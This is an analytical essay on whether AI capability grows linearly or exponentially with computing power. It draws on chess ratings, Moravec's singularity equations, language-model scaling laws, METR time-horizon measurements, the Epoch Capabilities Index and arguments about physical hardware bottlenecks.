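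In *truth from zero* (2017), the computer scientist Ken Regan estimated that perfect play would rate no higher than 3,500 or 3,600. The program Stockfish was then at about 3,400, and Felten expected a plateau within a few years, but it has not arrived. The Stockfish team reported gains of up to 46 points each for versions 17 and 18 and up to 44 for version 19, the last two in 2026. These are maximum gains against the previous version, so they probably don't add up to 136 points against other opponents. Regan's later course notes at the University at Buffalo give a wider range for perfect play, from 3,500 to 4,000.

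Skill at a game can reach a ceiling. On small boards, the programs trained by Jones and by Neumann and Gros reached perfect play, and their ratings stopped rising. But estimates of where the ceiling lies have been unreliable even for chess, and we can infer little about the limit for designing machines from the limit for one game.

### Scales with a meaning of their own

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad says that anyone who claims runaway growth must first name the quantity that grows. On his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly doubts that intelligence is a single quantity, because nobody can rank a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla on a single scale. A forecaster can avoid this problem by measuring something that matters for another reason and has independently defined units.

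**Error rate** is the measure Felten himself suggested for tasks such as recognising images. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, he supposes that a machine's error rate falls exponentially while the human rate stays the same. If people make mistakes 4% of the time and the machine's rate halves every year, the machine is useless until it reaches 4%. One year after that, it has made half of the improvement that was still possible at 4%, and after three years it has made seven eighths, so on a chart covering many years its value looks like a single step.

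The model leaves out cost, even though a machine that makes slightly more mistakes than people at a hundredth of the price can be valuable well before it overtakes them. It also treats every decision as separate. Felten acknowledges that doing one task better may make other tasks possible, which would add to the gain.

**Task length** shows how large that addition could be. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, consider a task of n steps, each with an error rate of ε, in which any error ruins the result. The longest task that a machine completes with probability q is approximately

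n = −ln(q)/ε

A machine with a 1% chance of error at each step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. Accuracy per step has risen by less than one percentage point, but the machine can do tasks ten times as long. If the error rate falls exponentially, the length of the tasks it can do grows exponentially. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the machine never notices and corrects one, so real systems may do better or worse.

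The time horizon, which expresses task length in hours of skilled human work, is a better unit than a chess rating because an hour means something outside the test. It is still imperfect, because a ten-hour task may be ten hours of easy work or may depend on one hard idea. The measured horizon also depends on which tasks the testers choose and what success rate they require.

Fogelson and colleagues show that the scale used to measure capability can determine whether a poorer developer catches up with a richer one. The richer developer's spending on computing grows exponentially, while the poorer one has a fixed budget and benefits only from better chips and algorithms. On a scale with a maximum, such as accuracy, the poorer developer eventually catches up. If capability is the logarithm of computing power, the gap widens forever. An engineer who checks a program's work every few hours will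 therefore care less and less which model she uses, while one who wants to delegate ever longer projects will keep paying for the best model.

**Economic value** has a natural unit, but prices depend on scarcity as well as usefulness. Fogelson and colleagues point out that any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, and few people would pay much for that ability. According to Altman, the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, so revenue could grow far more slowly than the amount of work AI does. Revenue can also exaggerate differences in ability, since a contract that goes to the best model pays the same whether its lead is tiny or large. Revenue still matters for forecasts because it determines whether developers can keep buying more computing power.

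**Research output** is the most relevant scale for Good's argument. If machines design machines, the useful measure of their skill is how much they raise the improvement rate k. A system that doubles k is twice as good at this job, whatever its score on other tests. But people and machines do research together, so it is hard to tell how much of k to credit to the machines.

### Moravec and the case for hardware

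Moravec first argued for the importance of hardware as a student at Stanford. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), he estimated that the human visual system applies 10,000 simple operations a second to a million-point image. The laboratory's computer needed 160 seconds to apply one such operation to the whole image, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. He wrote that "with enough power anything will fly", and compared AI researchers to inventors trying to build an aeroplane with a weak engine.

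John McCarthy, who founded the Stanford AI laboratory, disagreed in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976). He thought that even a billion times more processing power might not be enough with the ideas of the day, and that existing computers could perhaps reach human level with the right program. By Moravec's figures, the computer he was using should be able to process one image fully in 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so McCarthy proposed that he demonstrate a brute-force method for vision, if one existed, by running it slowly on that machine. This is a strong reply to the claim that only speed was missing, but a weaker one to the claim that researchers need fast machines to find the right method, because they can't test many ideas when each image takes 44 hours.

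Moravec's best evidence comes from 1960 to 1990, when, according to *Power and Presence* (1998), AI programs kept running at about 1 MIPS, or a million instructions per second. Computers became cheaper, but budgets shrank as quickly, and researchers moved from $10 million machines in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. The power available then rose to 10 MIPS by 1993 and over 100 by 1997, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and steer cars across the country. These areas had progressed much less in the previous thirty years, despite new ideas. New learning methods also contributed in the 1990s, though Moravec argues that they became practical only at about 100 MIPS.

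Chess was an exception to the stall, because computer companies paid for special machines. In Moravec's chart, the machines' rating rises from 800 in 1956 to 2,700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences a machine could examine grew ten-million-fold. The rating therefore rose 46 points a year, close to Felten's figure of 50. It rose 271 points for each tenfold increase in sequences examined, which is a strength exponent of 0.68. Moravec described nearly the same trend as a rise from beginner to world champion that Felten described as exponential effort producing linear progress.

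Moravec based his forecasts on the retina, the light-sensitive layer of the eye, which detects edges and movement at a million points about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs roughly 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes about 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS. He expected cheap computers of this power in the 2020s. In *Robots, After All* (2003), he added that robots with only 10,000 MIPS might be able to do almost any simple chore by 2020, and that robots would reach human-scale intelligence before 2050.

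The hardware forecast has been more accurate than the robot forecast. The computer in Unitree's H2 Plus performs about 20 times as many operations a second as Moravec estimated for the brain. These are four-bit operations, whereas Moravec counted additions of ten-digit numbers, which need about 34 bits. Even after dividing by eight or nine to allow for this, the robot has more than twice the computing power he thought necessary for a human mind. It has tens of thousands of times what he allotted to the household robot of 2020, which still doesn't exist. Either he greatly underestimated the computing power equivalent to a given amount of nerve tissue, or, as McCarthy thought, something besides hardware was also missing.

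Some evidence also counts against McCarthy's side. An AI researcher quoted by New Savanna (2026) describes spending months at Oxford designing specialised vision systems, until a simple one with far more training beat them in early 2021. He concluded that Moravec had been right in 1976. This is only an anecdote, but it describes the mechanism Moravec had in mind, in which computing power replaces careful design.

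### Moravec's equations

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, asks what happens when computers help to improve computers. He writes W for the world's knowledge and V for computer speed, in units chosen to remove all constants. He first assumes that each equal addition to knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor, so V = e^W, and then varies who produces the knowledge and how much it increases speed.

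| Who adds to knowledge | Effect of knowledge on speed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People, at a steady rate: dW/dt = 1 | V = e^W | V = e^t, an ordinary Moore's law |
| Computers alone: dW/dt = V | V = e^W | V = −1/t, infinite at t = 0 |
| People and computers: dW/dt = 1 + V | V = e^W | V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1), infinite at t = 0 |
| People and computers | V = W² | V = tan² t, infinite at t = π/2 |
| People and computers | V = W | V = e^t − 1, exponential |

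When computers work alone, dW/dt = e^W, so e^(−W)·dW = dt. Integrating gives −e^(−W) = t, and therefore V = e^W = −1/t, where t runs from negative values up to zero. The speed V is 1 at t = −1, 2 at t = −½ and 4 at t = −¼. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

Moravec thought V = e^W was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. He was surprised to find that V = W² still gives a singularity. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) replaced this model with dx/dt = x^p, where x is a single quantity that improves itself. If p is above 1, x becomes infinite in finite time, at t = 10 for p = 1.1 and at t = 100 for p = 1.01. If p is exactly 1, x grows exponentially.

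The programmer Hal Finney objected in a 1999 email discussion, *Re: Hans Moravec*, that knowledge would not keep growing in proportion to computing power, because returns diminish and large groups are hard to coordinate. Felten's logarithm is one version of this objection, and it fits into Moravec's scheme. Let people add knowledge at a steady rate and computers add only the logarithm of their speed, so that dW/dt = 1 + ln V. If V = e^W, then

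dV/dt = V·(1 + ln V)

Moravec solved this equation in 2003 and got V = e^(e^t − 1), a double exponential with no singularity. Felten's equation has the same logarithm but lacks the factor V, and it gives T·log T. The results differ because Moravec assumes that a new idea improves computers by a percentage, while Felten assumes that it adds a fixed amount.

The history of computing is evidence that each new idea increases speed by a percentage rather than a fixed amount, though the evidence is less clear than Moravec suggests. He explained Moore's law by a constant number of people whose ideas each multiply speed. But he also wrote that the computer and communication industries had become the largest on earth, so the number of people cannot have been constant. If the number of researchers had grown at the same rate as computing power, ideas that each added a fixed amount would have produced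 the same exponential growth. But at k = 0.33 per year, this would require 540,000 times as many researchers after 40 years, which is impossible. Ideas must therefore have largely multiplied speed, with each further percentage gain taking more work.

Growth economists often describe such a case as dV/dt = E·V^φ, where V is speed, E is research effort and φ measures how much past progress helps. If effort grows at a rate g, speed grows at g/(1 − φ). If the number of researchers grew by 5% a year, which is only a guess, then a growth rate k of 0.33 implies a φ of about 0.85.

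If computers do the research and their output is proportional to V^λ, the combined exponent is 0.85 + λ. By Moravec's rule, any λ above 0.15 then gives a singularity, at least if we ignore the time it takes to build factories and run experiments. If their output grows only with ln V, speed grows roughly as the seventh power of time, which is much faster than T·log T but eventually slower than any exponential, so there would be no explosion. Good's argument depends on whether research output follows a power law or a logarithm of computing power, and a straight line of chess ratings is compatible with both.

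## How measured AI capability has grown with computing power

Language models give better evidence than chess of how capability depends on computing power, because developers have trained them with amounts of computing that differ by many orders of magnitude. Computing power is most clearly related to how well a model predicts text.

### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its prediction error, or loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−2), or about 13.5%.

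In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that the loss falls as a small power of training computation:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Here C is the number of operations used in training, and the developer chooses the best model size for each C. Using ten times as much computing multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. A loss of 2 would become 1.78, and the typical probability of the right token would rise from 13.5% to 16.8%. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much computing. Epoch AI reports that the computing used to train the largest language models grows fivefold a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes 1.4 years and a millionfold increase takes 8.6 years.

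The exponent depends on what counts as error. Nobody can predict text perfectly, since a writer could often have chosen another word. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore gave the loss a floor:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The floor of 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. If the developer divides them between N and D in the best way, both of the other terms shrink as C to the power −0.34 × 0.28/(0.34 + 0.28), or −0.15. Ten times the computing then removes 30% of the avoidable error, and halving it takes about 90 times the computing instead of a million.

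*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) notes that such laws have predicted the results of larger training runs well over a limited range, though simple versions sometimes break down. Developers still use the measure. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #197*, OpenAI recently published its base models' perplexity, which is e^L, and suggested using it to track progress.

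### Weather, proteins, oil and games

Returns this small also occur outside language models. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of performance and computing power in five fields. For each field, they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power.

| Field | Data points | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation explained |
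|---|---|---|---|
| Three-day temperature forecasts | 22 | error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points more on a 100-point scale | 87% |
| Oil drilling by BP | 33 | success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% |
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |

The weather data are the most convincing. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) increased its computing power almost a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. The average error of its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into blocks and calculate how each affects its neighbours, so doubling the resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times the computing power. If the budget is fixed and chips improve at the recent rate for AI chips (k = 0.40), computing power takes almost six years to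 grow tenfold, which reduces the forecast error by a third of a degree.

Thompson and colleagues conclude that these fields need exponential growth in computing power for linear improvement. But the power laws they also fitted describe the weather data almost as well (92% of the variation, compared with 94% for the linear fit). The exponent for three-day forecasts is about 0.036, so ten times the computing power cuts the error by 8%, compared with 11% for the loss of a language model. The two formulas differ mainly outside the range of the data. If the linear trend continued, another billionfold increase in computing power would bring the error to zero, which is impossible for a chaotic system such as the weather.

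Two quantities that both rise over time will correlate even if neither affects the other. Weather forecasting offers better evidence of cause and effect. NOAA tests whether a model gives better forecasts when it runs for longer, and uses the results to justify buying a faster machine. Thompson told MIT News that performance jumps when a new supercomputer arrives. He also said that programmers have to redesign their methods to use 10 or 100 times more computing, so the share of improvement attributed to computing includes some of their work.

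The results for proteins and oil are much weaker. Of about 200 papers on protein folding, only five gave enough information to estimate the computing used. Two of the five describe AlphaFold 1 and 2, which also had better algorithms, and five data points are too few to separate the effect of algorithms from that of computing. For oil, the team had planned to study four companies but kept only BP. ExxonMobil and Total had too few data points, and Chevron's success rate often jumped between 0% and 100% from one year to the next. Drilling became harder as companies used up the easy sites, which lowered BP's success rate by 14 percentage points a year at constant computing power. BP's computing grew by 70% a year, enough to offset about 10 of those points.

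### Why a small fall in error can matter a lot

An 11% fall in loss can reflect a large improvement in a model's work, because the loss is an average over all tokens, and most of them hardly affect whether a piece of work succeeds. Suppose that nine tenths of a model's loss comes from unpredictable wording and one tenth from mistakes of fact or logic. If the model halves its mistakes and improves at nothing else, its loss falls by only 5%.

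When every step of a task has to be right, as in the calculation by Fogelson and colleagues, halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length of the tasks a model completes. The same gain in accuracy therefore adds more length when the model is already accurate. Going from 50% to 51% per step lengthens the task by 3%, while going from 98% to 99% lengthens it from 34 steps to 69. *The illusion of diminishing returns* (2025), by Sinha, Arun and colleagues, describes how ever smaller gains in accuracy per step can produce exponential growth in task length when language models carry out a plan they have been given.

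If mistakes per step fall as C^(−a), where C is computing power, task length grows only as C^a, so a small exponent stays small. With the exponent of 0.15 for avoidable loss, ten times the computing power would make tasks 42% longer. Measured task lengths have grown much faster than that, so the mistakes that spoil a task must have fallen faster than the avoidable loss. Developers have also trained models to reason step by step, check their work and use tools, which a law about predicting text does not cover.

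### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, directly measures the length of tasks these systems can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of a task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, a program scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate:

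p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the time horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance of success is 50%. If β is 1, success reaches 80% on tasks a quarter as long.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works on them, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon means an even chance of success on average across two-hour tasks, not on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's first set of tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Independent random mistakes at each step would not produce this pattern, so calculating the length of task an agent can complete from its mistakes per step gives only a rough guide.

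The original study found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026), using a larger set of tasks, estimates a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole period and 130.8 days since 2023. The shorter doubling time corresponds to a k of 1.94, or almost sevenfold growth a year. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy Lee, 2026) lists rounded values for all but the last model in the table.

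| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 16 hours |

The last two values are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, which left METR few with which to find where it would fail. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

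In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities continue to improve exponentially.

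### Has growth passed its turning point?

Exponential growth and the first half of an S-curve look alike. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. They estimated that the turning point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published in February 2026.

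Their curve was much closer to the data than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 instead of 340. They acknowledge that this comparison favours the S-curve, because they minimised the error in the horizon itself, while METR minimised the error in its logarithm. When error is measured in minutes, a large percentage error for an early model adds almost nothing to the total, so the last few models largely determine the shape of the S-curve. METR rejects such fits because small changes in early data can produce very different ceilings.

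Models released since then give a better test. An S-curve of this type reaches half its ceiling at the turning point. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed turning point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling should be no more than about four and a half hours. METR's newer tasks raise GPT-5's horizon to about three hours, which would put the ceiling near six. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview have estimated horizons of twice and almost three times that ceiling, respectively. The simple S-curve has failed, even allowing for the wide error bars on these estimates. The older exponential was also too slow, since doubling every seven months would have raised GPT-5's three-hour horizon to only about seven hours by the spring of 2026.

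Ge and colleagues proposed a second model that is harder to dismiss. It treats capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for training in step-by-step reasoning, which began with o1 in 2024. As progress on one slows, the other drives growth, so the product can look exponential until the last component levels off. Their fit places the turning points in November 2024 and June 2026. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's until July 2026 and then flattens.

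No published horizon for a later model tests that forecast precisely, but indirect evidence suggests progress has not plateaued. METR's November update still reports rapid improvement. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of 80,000 Hours, that the best available models now complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd inferred this from an index of other tests, so it is weaker evidence than a measured horizon. Ge and colleagues' broader point still holds: if a series of separate breakthroughs produced the exponential growth, its continuation depends on further breakthroughs.

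### Clean tests and real work

Other critics doubt that the time horizon measures useful ability. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues mainly that the tasks are unrealistic and that the group of people METR timed was too small and unrepresentative. METR itself noted that its tasks differ from real work in that a program can score every task, none involves dealing with other agents, and few punish a mistake. METR also thinks its times are probably too long, because the people it hires lack the background knowledge of someone who does the job every day.

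Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that success half the time is a low bar. Claude Mythos Preview's horizon is about four hours at 80% success, compared with 16 hours at 50%. METR replies that the two horizons have grown at similar rates, and that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all of them very short.

Data from inside AI companies suggest that this reply does not hold for real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks without help.

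| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's curve can convert these success rates into horizons. If typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, not much slower than on METR's own tasks. But β falls from 1.0 to 0.66, meaning that success declines less steeply with task length in October, and the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are rough because each month's curve is based on only two success rates, and the 80% horizons are extrapolations to much shorter tasks. Naam nevertheless also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and gives nine minutes for Google.

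Naam calculates that a forecast based on benchmark scores would put the 80% horizon 33 times higher than OpenAI's figure and 41 times higher than Google's. He concludes that charts of exponential progress are wrong about the real world. The OpenAI data support him on the agents' level of ability and on their reliability, and the agents still fail too many short tasks. But the length of task they can complete with 50% success is still growing exponentially and fast.

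In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for employees.

### Indexes that rise in a straight line

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. It uses a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness. A model's expected score on a benchmark rises along an S-curve of that steepness as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. The index can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, because other models' results link the benchmarks together. It can therefore track progress for longer than a single benchmark, which stops being useful once every new model scores nearly 100%.

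Epoch AI scaled the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In 2026 GPT-6 Astra reached 166, according to Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The index has therefore risen nearly linearly, by very roughly 16 points a year, while the time horizon has grown exponentially.

These two results describe the same progress. On any given benchmark, each additional index point multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor, much as each additional Elo point multiplies the odds of winning a chess game. Naam reports that five points have corresponded to about one doubling of the 80% time horizon on METR's tasks. Sixteen points would then correspond to about 3.2 doublings, or a ninefold increase in the time horizon.

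The index has not risen at a constant rate at every company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research and found that the company's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration.

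### Computing and algorithms

A better algorithm can have the same effect as more computing power. Researchers measure progress in algorithms by tracking how much computing it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. By this measure, the efficiency of training image-recognition models improved about threefold a year from 2012. Ho and colleagues estimate about sixfold a year for modern AI models. According to a study that Thompson and colleagues cite, a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion at the time.

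Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind combine hardware and algorithms into effective compute, which counts a doubling of algorithmic efficiency as a doubling of computing power. They multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for computing per dollar, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to 10. Using the sixfold estimate for algorithms instead would give 22.5. They say capability could grow linearly with effective compute, exponentially, or anywhere in between.

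The time horizon can narrow this down. If the horizon grows as a power of computing, the exponent is the horizon's improvement rate (1.94 since 2023) divided by computing's improvement rate.

| Measure of computing | Growth per year | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation of the largest language models | 5 times | 1.2 |
| Effective compute, estimate by Genewein and colleagues | 10 times | 0.84 |
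| Training computation × sixfold better algorithms | 30 times | 0.57 |

Algorithms improved while computing power grew, so the exponent of 1.2 reflects both. When effective compute, which includes better algorithms, is used instead, the exponent is between about 0.6 and 0.8. The chess and Go results of Thompson and colleagues give a similar figure, about 0.6, when strength is measured by the odds of winning. On this evidence, task length follows a power law with diminishing returns, and grows exponentially for as long as effective compute does. The task-length estimate is based on trends over a few years, and it attributes to effective compute any gains that came from better tools or from letting models reason for longer.

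Computing power also contributes to better algorithms. Researchers find them by running experiments, so a company with less computing power could test fewer ideas. Dividing progress between hardware and algorithms therefore probably understates how much of it depends on computing power.

AI systems now contribute to algorithmic progress too. METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, but the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Anthropic employees who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, while the index rose only about twice as fast. Some of this gap may arise because people often overestimate their own productivity and because the newest models had been in use for only part of the year. But the economists' formula, which includes diminishing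 returns, also implies that a large productivity gain for each researcher may produce a much smaller gain in the pace of progress.

### Where extra computing helps less

One exponent cannot describe all kinds of work. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering on the Epoch index. At five points per doubling, this six-point gap corresponds to more than a twofold difference in task length. Inside OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring a training run, 35% of those involving launching one, and 25% of those involving writing code to run finished models.

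Developers can use far more computing power to train models on tasks where a program can check the answer. The model tries a problem many times, and training reinforces the attempts that worked. This is easy to arrange for code and mathematics but hard for choosing a research direction. In METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Newsroom America also reports that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

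## The argument that slow hardware holds machine intelligence back

A computer can check code and mathematics by itself, but in other work the only way to check an answer is to move or measure something in the outside world. Some people therefore expect slow physical hardware to hold machine intelligence back. The full argument has five steps:

1. To matter, an intelligent machine has to observe the world and act on it.
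2. Sensors and actuators improve more slowly than computers.
3. More computing power cannot replace better sensors and actuators.
4. What the machine can do in the world therefore grows only as fast as its sensors and actuators improve.
5. Progress in machine intelligence is therefore linear.

The writers who come closest to this argument each make only part of it. In *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008), Kevin Kelly argues that AI has to act in the world and that thinking is no substitute for doing so. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He was responding to a scenario where a superhuman AI takes a few hours to work out how proteins fold, orders some by courier and has working nanotechnology within days. Kelly expects that not much would happen the day after such an AI appeared. He argues that nobody can discover how cells age by reading every existing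 paper and thinking hard, and that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. He writes that useful AI must be "embodied in the world", and that the world will often limit how fast it makes progress.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects much faster progress in *Machines of Loving Grace* but accepts some of the same limits. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The "speed of the outside world" would still limit them, because cells grow at a fixed speed and many experiments have to be done in sequence. He compares intelligence to an air force's pilots, who are little use without planes. He suggests asking how much extra intelligence would help with each task, and how soon.

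Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters, rather than intelligence. They compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that played chess against itself and within hours became better than any person. Self-driving cars also improved in a cycle, as better technology allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. But their progress took more than two decades because safety limited how much driving could be added in each round.

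This argument is about caution rather than slow hardware. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects more than its capabilities do. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, adds that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI systems, and that they should lie there.

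There is good evidence that motors and batteries improve more slowly than computers, but not that every sensor does. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research organisation Forethought published as a rough note, makes a similar claim about whole robots. It estimates that robot technology doubles in efficiency perhaps every one to four years, more slowly than AI chips and algorithms. A motor's power per kilogram takes 22 years to double, so the gap between robots and computers is much wider by that measure than by efficiency.

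None of these writers concludes that progress will be linear. Kelly even hopes that AI will speed up discovery significantly.

### A loop with one fast part

Suppose a robot takes 20 milliseconds to sense an object, 200 to work out what to do and 500 to move its arm, so one cycle takes 720 milliseconds. If its computer becomes 1,000 times as fast, the calculation takes 0.2 milliseconds, but the cycle still takes about 520. The robot completes only 38% more cycles in the same time. At computation's measured rate of improvement (k = 0.33), a thousandfold gain takes 21 years.

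Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law. If computing takes up a fraction p of the cycle and becomes s times as fast, the whole cycle speeds up by a factor of

1/(1 − p + p/s)

In the example, computing takes up 28% of the cycle (p = 0.28), so even an infinitely fast computer would make the cycle at most 1.38 times as fast. A second thousandfold gain in computing speed would save only another 0.2 milliseconds, while an arm that moved twice as fast would save 250 milliseconds. If computing took up 99% of the cycle, the first thousandfold gain would make the cycle 91 times as fast.

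Instead of deciding faster, the robot could keep spending 200 milliseconds on each decision and do 1,000 times as many calculations, which might let it choose a better movement. If it then grasped the object on the first attempt instead of the third, it would save two cycles, or 1,440 milliseconds, far more than the 200 milliseconds it could save by deciding faster. So although the example shows that slow actuators limit a robot's speed, it doesn't show that they limit the quality of its work.

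### Complements and substitutes

Economists have a standard formula for combining two inputs, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (a·C^ρ + (1 − a)·H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is what the machine achieves, C is computing power, H is the quality of the sensors and actuators, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to hardware, a buyer who wants the lowest cost raises the ratio of computing to hardware by σ%. The inputs are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. At exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = C^a·H^(1−a).

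The growth rate of Y is always a weighted average of the growth rates of the two inputs:

growth of Y = S × 0.33 + (1 − S) × 0.031

The 0.33 is the measured rate for computation, and 0.031 is the rate for motors, which here stand for all the physical hardware. The weight S is computing's share of the result. It changes over time according to

S/(1 − S) = a/(1 − a) × (C/H)^ρ

Computing improves faster than motors, so C/H keeps growing. If the inputs are complements (ρ < 0), S shrinks towards zero and Y eventually grows at the motors' rate. If they are substitutes (ρ > 0), S approaches 1 and Y eventually grows at computing's rate. If σ is exactly 1, S stays equal to a. The table starts both inputs at 1 and gives them equal weight, so Y initially grows at a rate of 0.18 in every case.

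| Elasticity σ | Growth rate after 10 years | After 20 years | In the long run | Total gain in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.031 | 3.7 times |
| 1 (middle case) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 37 times |
| 2 (substitutes) | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 203 times |

Capability grows at the rate of its slower-improving input only if the inputs are complements, and even then only after a delay. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, progress would be rapid for several years before the hardware began to hold it back, so a few years of fast improvement in robots would not rule out a bottleneck.

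There is good reason to think many tasks are complements in this sense. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call the slow tasks "weak links". In their formula, if every task but one had infinite output, total output would equal that of the remaining task.

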